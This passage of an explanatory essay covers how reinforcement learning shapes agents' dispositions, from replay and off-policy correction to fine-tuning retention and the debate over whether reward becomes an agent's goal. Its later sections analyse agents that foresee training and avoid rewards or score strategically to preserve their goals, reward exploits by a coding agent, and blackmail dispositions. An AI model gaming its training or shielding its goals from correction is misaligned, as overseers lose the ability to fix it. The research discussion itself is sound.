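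De Lavilléon and colleagues conclude that the mice were pursuing a goal, because they headed straight for the place. That is reasonable, but they did not confirm it with a devaluation test. The effect was already fading by the third and fourth trials, when no reward had followed, so the disposition the mice acquired was not yet a value, whether or not it was goal-directed.

In people, reactivating a memory can make something more appealing even if it was never rewarded itself. Wimmer and Shohamy showed this in 2012 with 28 volunteers in an fMRI scanner, according to Live Science's *Brain's Unconscious Bias Sways Decisions*. The volunteers first saw pairs of pictures. Later, they saw some of the pictures without their partners, and these led to money. When the volunteers then chose between the partners, they tended to prefer those whose paired picture had led to money. The bias was stronger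 when the hippocampus was more active, the associated memory became active again, and memory and reward regions were more closely connected.

Neither averaging nor an eligibility trace would produce this result, since the preferred picture was absent whenever money arrived. The picture received credit through an association that the volunteers had formed earlier. A single reward can therefore also strengthen things that are only associated with what was present. The father who walked in as the child tasted the lollipop might become somewhat more appealing, and so might the car that the child associates with him.

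Reactivation at the time of reward predicted the later bias, which suggests that at least some of the appeal had spread by then. The volunteers could also have worked out the connection when they had to choose, since people and mice can both infer links between things they have never experienced together (Barron, 2020). The volunteers were awake and doing a task, so the result concerns reactivation during experience, not replay in sleep. It also doesn't show how long the bias lasts.

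### When replay makes choices less flexible

If people at rest mainly replay what they already prefer, their preferences could become harder to change. In *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, Eldar, Lièvre and colleagues (2020) used MEG to look for this pattern. Volunteers moved between eight pictures, each worth a certain number of points, and had to discover which moves led where. Some trials allowed one move and others two, and the best first move often depended on how many were allowed. The researchers later changed the points, and then swapped the positions of some pictures.

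People who adapted well to these changes replayed more during the task, and then changed the choices they had replayed. People who adapted poorly replayed more during the breaks, mostly the routes they had preferred before. This is a correlation, so replaying preferred routes may make people rigid, or rigid people may replay those routes because their preferences were already more firmly established.

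After seeing the result of a move, the flexible people were also more likely to replay moves that had turned out badly. *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay* (Antonov, Gagne et al., 2022) explains this with a model that chooses replays by their gain but also forgets. As it forgets, its estimate of each move's value drifts towards the average reward so far. If the average is 5, the estimate for a good move worth 8 might fall to 7, and the estimate for a bad move worth 2 might rise to 3. The learner keeps choosing the good move and so corrects that estimate through experience, but it rarely tries the bad one and relies mainly on replay to remember how bad it is.

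Replaying bad moves seemed to help. People were slightly more likely to choose differently after strong replay of a move, although the average correlation was only 0.04. In Antonov's model, replay corrects the learner's faded estimates of how good each move is, provided it still remembers where each move leads. If it has forgotten that too, it treats each move as though it could lead almost anywhere, and replay makes good and bad moves look more alike. The learner can't detect the harm, because it uses the same faulty memory to judge whether a replay will help. A preference can therefore weaken during rest although nothing in the world has changed. So far, this harmful effect has been shown only in the model.

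Replay during breaks can also make people more flexible. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, participants learned the first step of a task and later, separately, learned that the rewards at the second step had changed. They then had to combine what they had learned to choose well at the first step. Participants whose brains reactivated the first step more during rest did this better, although fMRI could not show whether they replayed the steps in sequence. Unlike Eldar's inflexible participants, who replayed routes they already liked, these participants reactivated an old choice that a new reward had made worth reconsidering.

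## Learning from behaviour the current agent did not produce

When an animal replays a memory or an agent draws on a replay buffer, it learns from what an earlier version of itself did. A child can also learn from what someone else did. Suppose he watches his older brother climb onto the kitchen counter and find a lollipop. The child climbs up on only one in a thousand visits to the kitchen, so he would rarely have learned this from his own experience.

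If climbing earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the average push towards climbing under the policy gradient rule with no baseline is roughly the step size times the share of visits that include a climb. That share is 0.001 for the child's own visits and 0.5 for his brother's, so applying the same rule to his brother's visits would make the push 500 times as strong. Off-policy data can therefore strengthen actions a learner would hardly ever have taken, whereas on-policy data mostly strengthen what it already does.

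### Discounting a stale action

The policy gradient rule assumes that the data come from the current policy. *Importance weighting* corrects for data that don't. The learner multiplies each update by the ratio between its own probability of taking the action, $\pi_\theta$, and the probability $q$ with which the source of the data took it:

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{q(a\mid s)},\qquad \sum_a q(a\mid s)\,\rho\,f(a)=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,f(a)$$

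The second equation holds for any quantity $f$, including the update itself, so the weighted average over old data equals the average over fresh data from the same situation. The brother's climbs get a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, which brings the average push back down to 0.001. A full correction therefore removes the extra push towards climbing that made the brother's example instructive.

Now suppose an older version of an agent chose some action half the time, and the current version chooses it 5 per cent of the time. The weight is 0.1, so a stored success with that action counts a tenth as much as a fresh one. An action that has instead gone from 5 to 50 per cent gets a weight of 10, and a few such experiences can swamp the rest. *Truncated importance sampling* caps the weight. Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, uses a cap of 2. PPO instead maximises a clipped objective, in which $A$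 is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

Once the clipped term is the smaller one, changing the policy slightly has no effect on the objective, so the experience produces no update. The size of the update, compared with fresh experience, is then:

| Probability then → now | $\rho$ | Capped at 2 | PPO, good outcome | PPO, bad outcome |
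|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.50 → 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 → 0.50 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

PPO stops adjusting an action's probability once it has moved far enough in the right direction. It does not limit the update when an action has become much more likely and turns out badly, as the last cell shows.

Neither method can correct for an action that the source of the data never took, because there is no experience to reweight. A ratio for one action also does not account for how the learner got into the situation. Correcting for that requires multiplying the ratios of all the steps, and the product quickly becomes very large or very small. If a language model has become 5 per cent more likely to write each of 100 tokens, the weight for the whole answer is 131, and if it has become 5 per cent less likely, the weight is 0.006.

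### Language models that learn from old answers

Some answers take a language model much longer to write than others, so developers often let some machines keep writing answers while others update the weights. The answers therefore come from an older version of the model than the one being updated.

Pan trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on school mathematics problems and refreshed the copy of the model that wrote the answers only every 96 updates. In three runs without correction for the stale copy, accuracy peaked at 73 to 74 per cent and then collapsed, ending at 10, 11 and 28 per cent. With capped importance weights, it ended at 76 to 79 per cent. When Pan refreshed the copy every 64 updates, the uncorrected runs did not collapse and ended at 74 to 78 per cent.

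Pan at first mistook the uncorrected runs for ordinary PPO. The software computed the ratio against the learner's own recomputed probabilities instead of the old copy's, so the ratio was always 1 and PPO's limit on it never took effect. In a separate setup, a queue fed the model the same first batch for 33 updates, and all four importance-weighted runs later fell to a reward of zero. With a new batch for every update, two runs reached 0.70. Comparisons of off-policy methods can evidently depend on details that few papers report.

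The damage depends on how far the policy has moved, so the step size matters as well as the delay. Song, Xu and colleagues varied both when training Llama models with one and three billion weights in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026). The largest stable step size was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes. Among runs that collapsed, halving the step size roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse. A run with small steps can therefore look stable only because training ended before it would have collapsed.

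*GAC* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Training with no delay stayed stable, while delays of 8, 16 and 32 updates led to collapse after about 220, 150 and 130 steps, respectively. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) traces one such collapse to extreme weights for whole answers. Suppose one answer in a batch of eight has a weight of 8 and the other seven have 0.1 each. The usual formula for the effective number of samples, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives 1.2, so the batch average is almost as noisy as a single answer.

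Discarding the oldest answers as a technical safeguard can also change the mix of experiences the agent learns from. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that harder problems tend to need longer answers, which take longer to write, so a rule that rejects the oldest answers may reject those to hard problems most often.

A learner that acts and updates with the same weights avoids all of these problems. This is an advantage of online updates, but a batch learner gets most of this benefit if its batches are recent and its steps are small.

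### Two agents, one stream of experience

If experience alone determined what a learner does, two identical learners given the same experience should end up behaving alike. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested something close to this with pairs of kittens. They coupled each pair so that both kittens saw the same things but only one controlled where they went, and only the kitten in control developed adequate vision.

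*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) compared two agents trained on the same data. An active agent played Atari games and learned from its own replay buffer. A passive agent with the same design but different random starting weights learned from exactly the same batches in the same order. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally did much worse than the active one when it played the games itself. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than three quarters of the situations the active agent encountered.

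The researchers considered three causes. The passive agent might build on its own faulty value estimates, since each estimate in Q-learning depends on others. The data might contain too few examples of actions the active agent thought were bad. Or the network might generalise wrongly from the actions it had seen to those it hadn't. They separated these by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
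|---|---|
| Learned from the active agent's value estimates | Only slightly better |
| Active agent made more random moves | Closer to the active agent |
| Larger replay buffer | Somewhat better, but still fell well behind |
| More updates on the same data | Worse |
| Wider networks, in simple control tasks | Closer to the active agent |
| Shared all but the last layer with the active agent | About as good as the active agent |
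| 10 to 20 per cent of its data from its own play | Much better |
| Half of its data from its own play | As good as the active agent |

Faulty estimates that build on each other therefore made the problem worse, but the main cause was wrong generalisation from a narrow set of actions. Suppose both agents overestimate a move that the active agent rarely makes. If the active agent comes to prefer that move, it tries it, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. The passive agent can come to prefer the move too, but it cannot try it, so its mistake stays.

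In a stricter version, the researchers trained one agent, froze it and let an exact copy keep learning from the frozen agent's play. The copy started with all the dispositions it needed, and the frozen agent used those same dispositions in the data. The copy's performance still collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. It collapsed even when the copy only had to predict the returns that followed each action, which is a supervised task. Dispositions can therefore decay even when every experience supports them, because the updates also change how the learner responds to things the data don't include.

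Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset unless something else constrains it. They measured only scores, not goals. The methods in the next experiment add such a constraint.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains an agent only on recorded experience, so the agent cannot try actions itself. Most offline algorithms are *pessimistic*: they assume that actions missing from the recordings would turn out badly. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found that such algorithms can learn good behaviour even when the rewards are useless or reversed.

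In one task, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forwards quickly without falling. The researchers replaced the true rewards in the recordings with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. An algorithm called ATAC, trained on these altered recordings, often did better than the agents that had produced the recordings, and sometimes better than ATAC trained on the true rewards.

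An example with made-up numbers shows how pessimism can do this. Let the discount factor be 0.99 and the lowest possible reward −1 per step. Under a reversed reward, hopping gives −0.5 per step, so hopping forever is worth −50. Falling over after ten steps would be worth about −5 if the episode ended there. However, the recordings stop at a fall, and a pessimistic learner assumes the worst possible value, −100, for whatever comes next. Falling after ten steps is then worth about −95, so the robot keeps hopping even though the reversed reward penalizes it.

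Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises whatever reward it has, subject to staying within the recorded situations in the long run. Whether this produces good behaviour depends on the data. Recordings of the hopping robot favour good behaviour because bad runs end early, so the robot can stay in familiar situations only by staying upright. When the researchers trained on wrong rewards for this robot, they also removed the records of falls ending an episode, so pessimism had to discourage falling instead.

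The effect was weaker or absent in other experiments. When the recordings came from many different policies, an agent had several ways to stay within the behaviour they covered, and agents trained with wrong rewards usually did worse than those trained with the true ones. The recordings of another simulated robot, the half-cheetah, all lasted 1,000 steps whether it ran well or badly, and with wrong rewards the algorithms could, in most cases, at best match plain imitation. The choice of algorithm also mattered. CQL, another popular method, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on a walking robot. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, so these failures are as well supported as the successes.

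The hopping robot was trained with every reward set to zero, so it was never rewarded for moving forwards. Its disposition to hop probably served to avoid unfamiliar situations, which happened to coincide with what the designers wanted. In that sense, the robot followed a systematic proxy. If the most familiar thing in the recording had been bad, the robot would have behaved badly even with the right reward.

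### Does learning from one's own behaviour cause reward exploits?

Some people on AI safety forums cite these results to argue that online learning is the main source of reward exploits, such as a boat in a racing game circling to collect points and never finishing. They use "online" in the broader sense of learning through interaction, which includes PPO. Their argument is therefore about whose behaviour produces the data, and it does not favour batch updates over single ones.

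The argument is partly right. An exploit that nobody has tried cannot be in the recordings, and pessimism gives a learner no incentive to look for one. An agent that explores can find such an exploit by luck and then repeat it, as Cursor's coding agent did when it learned to make invalid tool calls. Online agents also lack a built-in preference for familiar situations that could counteract a wrong reward.

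But this protection depends on pessimism and favourable data. An offline learner with the wrong reward can learn an exploit from a single successful example in the recordings, and Li and colleagues found that more varied recordings made agents more sensitive to the reward. The passive Atari agents had no pessimism and often overestimated the value of untested actions. An agent that acts on such estimates is following an error in its own predictions, which may be no better for the designer than a reward exploit.

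Critics of the argument add that a learner which avoids everything untried will acquire few new abilities. The hopping robot is a modest counterexample, since it learned to hop continuously from recordings full of falls, but it did so by joining pieces of behaviour already in the recordings. A system that has to discover new methods needs to explore, so its designers would have to give up much of the protection that comes from avoiding untried actions.

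### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Language models usually get their dispositions in stages. A model first learns to predict text, then learns to imitate example answers in *supervised fine-tuning*. Often it then goes through reinforcement learning or *preference training*, in which it learns to favour one of two answers. Each stage could overwrite the dispositions from earlier ones.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared imitation (supervised fine-tuning) with reinforcement learning (GRPO). They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot, on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old tasks. Performance on old tasks hardly changed as models learned the new task with GRPO, but it fell substantially with supervised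 fine-tuning, especially when the new task was mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers *on the new task* had shifted from those of the original model $\pi_0$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\Vert\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

This explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small test network and 71 per cent in the language models. The size of the weight changes explained at most 58 per cent in the small network.

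Shenfeld and colleagues investigated why reinforcement learning changed the model less by comparing four methods that differed in whether they used on-policy data and whether they penalized wrong answers. The model kept its old abilities better under both on-policy methods, including one that only trained it to imitate its own correct answers, and penalties made little difference.

Their theoretical explanation is that policy gradient training finds the policy closest to the starting policy among all those that always answer correctly. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, right answer A 30 per cent and right answer B 10 per cent. The closest policy that is always right gives A 75 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent. Imitating a teacher who always writes B would make the model equally accurate but move it much further from its starting policy.

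The theorem idealises training, and the plain rule from the earlier sections behaves a little differently here. Because the model gives answer A three times as often as B, A gets reinforced more often. With very small steps, by the time the model is right 99 per cent of the time, it gives A about 95 per cent of the time. This is still far closer to the original model than always giving B, but on-policy training has nearly eliminated B, a correct answer, because it was less common at the start.

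Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same contrast in models with up to eight billion weights. Their tests of old abilities included two that check how a model handles harmful requests, so they covered some dispositions as well as skills. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the other tests, in percentage points:

| Training | Following instructions | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
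|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a larger model | +25.2, lost 27.8 | +11.1, lost 38.5 | +25.5, lost 36.4 |
| REINFORCE | +17.8, lost 7.7 | +8.6, lost none | +7.5, lost none |
| GRPO | +18.4, lost 3.4 | +14.6, lost none | +60.4, lost none |

Removing GRPO's penalty for straying from the original model made little difference in most cases. The model forgot little or nothing when it imitated correct answers that it had written at the start of each pass through the training set. Batches therefore seem to be fine for keeping old dispositions, as long as the learner produced them fairly recently.

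The explanation in *RL's Razor* implies that a model should forget little if it imitates only its own correct answers from before training, because its target should be the correct policy closest to the original model. Yet Chen and colleagues found that models trained this way forgot a great deal. Repeated training on a limited set of answers may have pushed them well past the target, though this is a guess. Across their experiments, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so distance from the original model explains at most part of the forgetting.

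In Chen and colleagues' simulations, on-policy training also caused forgetting once the new task was far enough from anything the learner already did. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test agents like DQN, which interact with an environment but learn from older data.

### Which stage gives a model its stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed during training. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the topic. The researchers call these stances values, but a stated opinion need not be a goal, and they did not test whether the models would act on it.

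Supervised fine-tuning changed the stances early. Llama 3 3B became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration when it was trained to imitate WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, instead made it 15 points more supportive, although neither dataset was meant to teach opinions.

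Standard preference training usually had a smaller effect. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed similar stances and differed in style. However, one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca had raised it on immigration.

The researchers then made 9,453 pairs of answers with opposite stances and rewarded one side. On immigration, when they rewarded support:

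| Method | Source of the answers | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | The model itself, scored by a reward model | None |
| SimPO | The fixed pairs | +15 points |
| DPO (direct preference optimisation) | The fixed pairs | +53 points |

When opposition was rewarded instead, PPO again changed almost nothing, and DPO moved the model only part of the way. This fits the idea that on-policy training preserves existing dispositions. But PPO also had a penalty for straying from the fine-tuned model, which may partly explain the result, since weakening it allowed larger changes.

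An informal study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggests that the early stages of training matter in large commercial models too. The team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the released ones. The fine-tuned and released models were very similar in how often they refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones, or cheated on a programming task. The team warns that this may not hold for other models or for future versions of Gemini.

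These results suggest that preserving old dispositions and acquiring new ones call for different data. On-policy training tends to preserve what the model does outside the new task, including unwanted dispositions. A model that already follows a systematic proxy will probably still follow it after such training unless the new rewards count against it. Training on other agents' behaviour can erase old dispositions, but it is also the quicker way to introduce one the model rarely shows. If a model gives a certain kind of answer once in a million tries and training samples eight answers per question, that kind of answer will appear about once every 125,000 questions, whereas a single demonstration provides it immediately.

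On-policy training can still greatly strengthen dispositions that are uncommon but not absent, as the 60-point gain on arithmetic puzzles shows. It is therefore most likely to preserve dispositions that the new task neither rewards nor penalises.

In a follow-up, the team at Google DeepMind found that when an unwanted disposition comes from fine-tuning examples, deleting the examples that show it often works surprisingly poorly. The traits the team studied included negative emotion, confusion about the date and, in a highly contrived scenario, blackmail. Some dispositions may therefore spread through examples that don't openly display them.

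## Agents that can foresee how an experience will change them

Most of the learners described so far influenced their own training but could not predict the result. A more capable learner might predict it and act accordingly, as people do. Many people refuse heroin because they expect it to feel so good that they would want more and neglect everything else. Someone who fears that a career in corporate law would make them greedier may turn down a prestigious law school, even though the money would be useful. If an artificial agent could make choices like these, its current goals would help determine which rewards it learned from.

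### What a reward strengthens

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward changes an agent but does not necessarily become what the agent wants. Suppose someone goes out for pizza with friends. The first bite is rewarding, so credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "it will be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby". None of these thoughts is about reward, so the person comes to care about friends and pizza. If they had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the same bite would have strengthened an interest in reward itself.

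Turner applies this to an artificial agent whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a bin. When the reward arrives, the network is mostly processing trash and bins, so the reward strengthens dispositions such as grabbing trash in the middle of its view. Later the agent learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but it can predict that doing so would make it press the button more and more. Turner expects an agent that wants trash in bins to leave the button alone, because it would put no trash away if it spent its time pressing the button.

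Turner argues that training equally favours everything that goes with reward, so reward is only one candidate goal alongside sweets and redness. This answers the common reply that training favours agents that earn a lot of reward and so should favour agents that want it. But reward differs from the other candidates because no episode can separate it from itself, so an agent that seeks reward and predicts it correctly never forgoes reward by pursuing its goal. Turner's conclusion holds only if the agent meets few episodes that separate its goal from reward, or if something stops those episodes from changing the agent.

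In November 2022, Turner withdrew part of the argument, the general claim that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. The three-cue example shows why this claim was inaccurate. No cue influences the first approach, but if that approach succeeds, the influence of every cue present is strengthened. The size of the change depends on what would have made the action more likely, whether or not it did. A thought about reward could therefore gain influence without having affected the choice, as long as the network represented it at the time.

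It then matters whether the network represents reward at all when reinforcement learning begins. In 2022, Turner saw no more reason for an early agent to think about reward than about the blue walls of the room it was cleaning. In 2025, he conceded that he had not understood what pretraining does. A language model has already been trained on text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking agents more likely than he did then, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce them unless trainers try to.

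As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model could edit its own reward function but did so in fewer than one in 500 of about 33,000 trials. This is weak evidence about motives, since a model could leave the reward function alone and still choose all its ordinary actions to get reward. He accepts that researchers have no reliable way to test for this.

He also added a note in September 2023 that limits the essay to policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, used without a built-in model of the environment. An agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward does pursue reward, by design. *When is reward ever the optimization target* raises the objection that this restriction doesn't save the argument, because PPO can train a network that itself works like a planning agent. Suppose PPO trains a network on thousands of bandits, each with a different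 best arm, and the network sees the payoffs as it plays. To do well, it has to learn within each episode which arm gives the most reward, and it could develop a general disposition to find out what earns reward and do it. The objection also allows for the reverse case, in which an algorithm with a built-in model produces an agent that does not pursue reward, so the type of algorithm does not determine whether the agent pursues reward.

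### A reward the agent would rather not get

Critics of Turner's argument can point to theorems that certain algorithms eventually find the best policy. In *value iteration*, the algorithm repeatedly passes value estimates back from each state to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world is worth 1,000, the journey takes 365 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, the drug adds 25.5 to the value of setting out. An agent whose best local option is worth 10 will therefore make the journey.

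Turner replies that these theorems assume the algorithm takes every state and action into account, and a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. He and others describe an agent that could instead avoid some experiences. It has learned to love raspberries, each of which earned it a reward of 1, and comes to a maze containing a blueberry with a reward of 100. The agent can stay out if it foresees that this reward would strengthen blueberry-seeking and lead it to pick fewer raspberries in future.

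As with the two-armed bandit, the average push towards blueberries is proportional to

$$q\,(1-q)\,(100-1)$$

where $q$ is the probability of choosing the blueberry. At $q=0$ the push disappears, however large the reward. But the agent has to be very reliable. Suppose $q$ is one in a million and the step size is 0.1. Under the plain rule without a baseline, a single slip raises the blueberry's weight by 10 and lowers the raspberry's by 10, and the probability of choosing the blueberry jumps to 99.8 per cent. Averaging that slip with 999 ordinary episodes, or making every step a thousand times smaller, would keep the probability close to one in a million. Animals that learn from one event would therefore have most reason for caution.

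Some critics find this combination of abilities odd. If the agent can predict that the blueberry will change it, it can presumably also predict a reward of 100, and a planning agent would then take the blueberry to get that reward. One critic offered to bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model, would do so.

The disagreement is about how the agent scores its plans. An agent that adds up predicted rewards will enter the maze. An agent that scores plans with a value estimate learned from past raspberries might not, because it hasn't learned to value blueberries. But planning algorithms usually train their value estimates on the results of their own planning, so a large predicted reward would soon raise the estimate for the maze. To keep avoiding the maze, the agent would have to keep its judgement of outcomes separate from its predictions of reward. People do this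 to some extent. They avoided vices long before anyone knew about reward circuits, because they noticed that each indulgence made the next one more likely.

### Scoring well in order to stay the same

Other theorists predict instead that a raspberry lover who understands its training will eat the blueberry, so that training leaves its love of raspberries intact. The two predictions assume different kinds of training.

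A learner that changes as it lives is like a person offered an addictive drug. The experience would directly change its preferences, so it has reason to refuse. Selection on whole episodes is more like evolution. Suppose an animal has a gene for loving raspberries and wants as many raspberries eaten as possible, by anyone. It should eat some itself, but it can get more eaten by having many descendants, who will carry the gene and eat raspberries too, so it should also eat blueberries if they help it have descendants.

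Suppose each agent leaves copies in proportion to its score. All the agents love raspberries, but 1 per cent eat blueberries for strategic reasons and score 100, while the rest score 1. After one round of selection, the strategists make up 50 per cent of the population, and after two rounds they make up 99 per cent. They still love raspberries and would go back to eating them if selection stopped.

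Policy gradient training fits neither picture exactly, because it changes parts of an agent instead of copying the whole, even when it updates only at the end of an episode. If training acts on whole policies, each policy should earn as much reward as it can in every episode, but if it acts on parts, the agent should earn reward only for things it values, even if its total score falls.

An agent that eats a blueberry to get raspberries later may not be able to protect itself this way. When the reward arrives, the agent is both seeing the blueberry and following its plan, so training can strengthen a plain liking for blueberries along with the strategy.

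| What the reward changes | Result of eating the blueberry | Best choice for a raspberry lover |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's preferences, while it lives | It wants blueberries more | Refuse |
| The number of copies of the whole agent | More agents that love raspberries | Eat |
| Parts of the agent, after the episode | A stronger strategy, a stronger liking for blueberries, or both | Depends on which part gains more |

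This suggests a way to detect agents that reason about their training. A trainer could mix episodes that select whole policies with episodes that update parts of a policy, and tell the agent which is which. If the agent consistently scored higher in the episodes that select whole policies, it would probably be taking the training process into account. The trainer could also hide the difference, so that the agent could not fully adapt to either kind. The person who proposed this called it hare-brained, and a clever agent could presumably recognize the labelled version as a test.

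### What deliberate avoidance requires

An agent must already have a goal before it can avoid a reward because of how that reward would change it. The baby with the first lollipop has few goals to protect, and an agent early in training may have only habits. Turner therefore advises keeping the reward button away from an agent until it can predict what pressing it would do, much as parents keep cocaine away from a crib. This requirement doesn't depend on when updates occur. Brown and Young's maze agents kept traces of early goals without any apparent ability to predict their own updates, so a lasting goal doesn't prove foresight.

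The agent must also predict how the experience will change it. An online learner has some advantage because it can notice the changes as they happen. For example, someone who smokes one cigarette and then wants another has learned something about their own learning process. A batch learner's weights stay fixed within an episode, so it has to find out about its updates another way, such as by reading about them. Language models trained in batches have reasoned about their training.

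Foreseeing a change doesn't help an agent prevent it unless the agent can control what it experiences. An agent can deprive a disposition of training data only if its own behaviour produces that data. It can't avoid an example that a trainer puts in a fine-tuning set, and it may not be able to avoid an experience that its algorithm makes it try at random. A batch also gives it more chances to fail. If 256 copies of an agent each have a one in 1,000 chance of acting on the disposition, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one will, although averaging over the batch will weaken the effect.

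Finally, the agent must care about what happens after it has changed, and how far ahead it must care depends on when updates happen. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, the agent can pick one raspberry per step, and eating a blueberry at step 10 would end its interest in raspberries. If the change happens at once, the agent loses that step's raspberry and the 90 that would have followed, so it has a strong reason to refuse even if it cares only about the present episode. If the change comes after the episode, the agent gives up only one raspberry in that episode, and it has a strong reason to refuse only if it also cares about later episodes. Training that scores each episode separately doesn't directly reward caring about later ones, so that concern would have to develop as a side effect.

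Online updates therefore make deliberate avoidance easier, but a batch learner could also do it if it understood its training, controlled its own data and had goals that extended beyond the episode.

### Would training favour reward-seeking anyway?

Critics also object that an agent that understands the world well will usually get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should then favour reward-seeking over time, even if the advantage is small. In the selection example, a disposition that scores 2 per cent higher would grow from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about 460 rounds.

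The same critics argue that if training could strengthen only the thoughts a network already had, a language model that began with statistical associations between words would never have learned to represent their meaning. Turner largely concedes this point in his November 2022 correction. He adds that reinforcement learning differs because a language model in pretraining receives the correct next word every time, while a reinforcement learner gets feedback only on the actions it tries. If a disposition would earn a higher score, that is a good reason to expect it to develop, but it doesn't show how the learner would acquire it.

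Defenders of the avoidance argument rely mainly on incomplete exploration. Designers don't want an agent that explores so thoroughly that it destroys itself, so they will presumably build agents that can look ahead and decide against some experiments. The same ability would let an agent avoid a reward that would change its goals. If its first few rewards happen to make it care about the task, it might then avoid every situation in which reward doesn't match success at the task.

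Deliberate avoidance is a plausible defence against rare, obvious temptations but a poor one against small errors spread throughout training. If reward and task diverge only when the agent seizes control of the reward button, it can easily stay away. But if people score the agent's answers, small gaps between what they want and what they reward will appear constantly. An agent can't avoid those gaps without avoiding its work, and Cursor's coding agent came across both of its exploits during ordinary work. The defenders reply that a slightly higher score doesn't guarantee a disposition's success, since training methods can also favour some dispositions for other reasons, such as a penalty on large weights. That is true, but those reasons have nothing to do with the agent's foresight.

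The critics also doubt that people are good evidence of how an agent trained purely by reward would act. Turner thinks most people don't *wirehead*, meaning they don't seek direct stimulation of their reward circuits, because they have learned to care about other things and don't want to lose those values. But human drives may not come only from learning by reward. A person's fear of death or hopes for their children are hard to explain by rewards during their lifetime, and evolution may have shaped them more directly. If so, people who refuse drugs don't show what such an agent would do.

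Some defenders answer that a reinforcement learning system can contain other parts, such as a model that learns to predict what the system will see, and still get many of its goals from reward. They also prefer the weaker conclusion that a trained agent will not *necessarily* try to maximise reward. The human evidence supports this conclusion fairly well, because it shows that a learner with a reward system can refuse a large reward to protect its other goals. It doesn't show how often reinforcement learning would produce such a learner.

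Designers would have mixed feelings even if agents often avoided experiences that would change their values. An agent that can avoid becoming addicted to its reward button could use the same ability to protect a goal that its designers got wrong, by avoiding the episodes that might have corrected it.

### Keeping good motives in a learner that never stops

An agent with good goals may also be unable to protect them, because it can avoid only the changes it foresees. Steven Byrnes, who researches how AI built on the brain's principles might behave, treats continual learning as a central problem in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can learn to do most of what people can. In *The technical alignment problem*, another part of the series, he describes the main task as giving such a system the motives its designers intended.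 If the system never stops learning, the designers also have to make those motives last.

Today's language models change their weights during training but not during ordinary use. Byrnes gives the example of a system that reads that demand usually falls when prices rise, and then reads studies in which a minimum wage did not cause unemployment. A language model that encounters this conflict in training can resolve it by changing its weights, but one that encounters it in use can work on it only in its temporary activity. A brain-like system would resolve it the same way in either case and build on the answer afterwards. Byrnes considers this a great advantage because developers have to solve the problem of learning only once. It also means that the system's goals could keep changing after its developers finish testing it.

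In the March 2026 revision of his argument, Byrnes compares such a system to a newly sworn-in president who sincerely wants to serve the public and fears becoming corrupt. The president has no reliable way to decide what their future self will want, but they can take precautions, such as giving an honest accountant the passwords to their bank accounts and asking to be reported for anything suspicious, or meeting regularly with a friend who will tell them the truth. Each precaution deals with a danger the president has already thought of. An AI that behaves ethically today will likewise read new books and have new ideas, and nobody can be sure that it will behave ethically in six months.

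The president also can't rely on refusing dangerous experiences. They can refuse heroin because its effects are well known, but they may have to read a book to find out how it will change their outlook. If they avoided everything with uncertain effects, they couldn't do the job. The brain's slower memory may screen out some passing influences, but it would not screen out an idea the president returned to every day.

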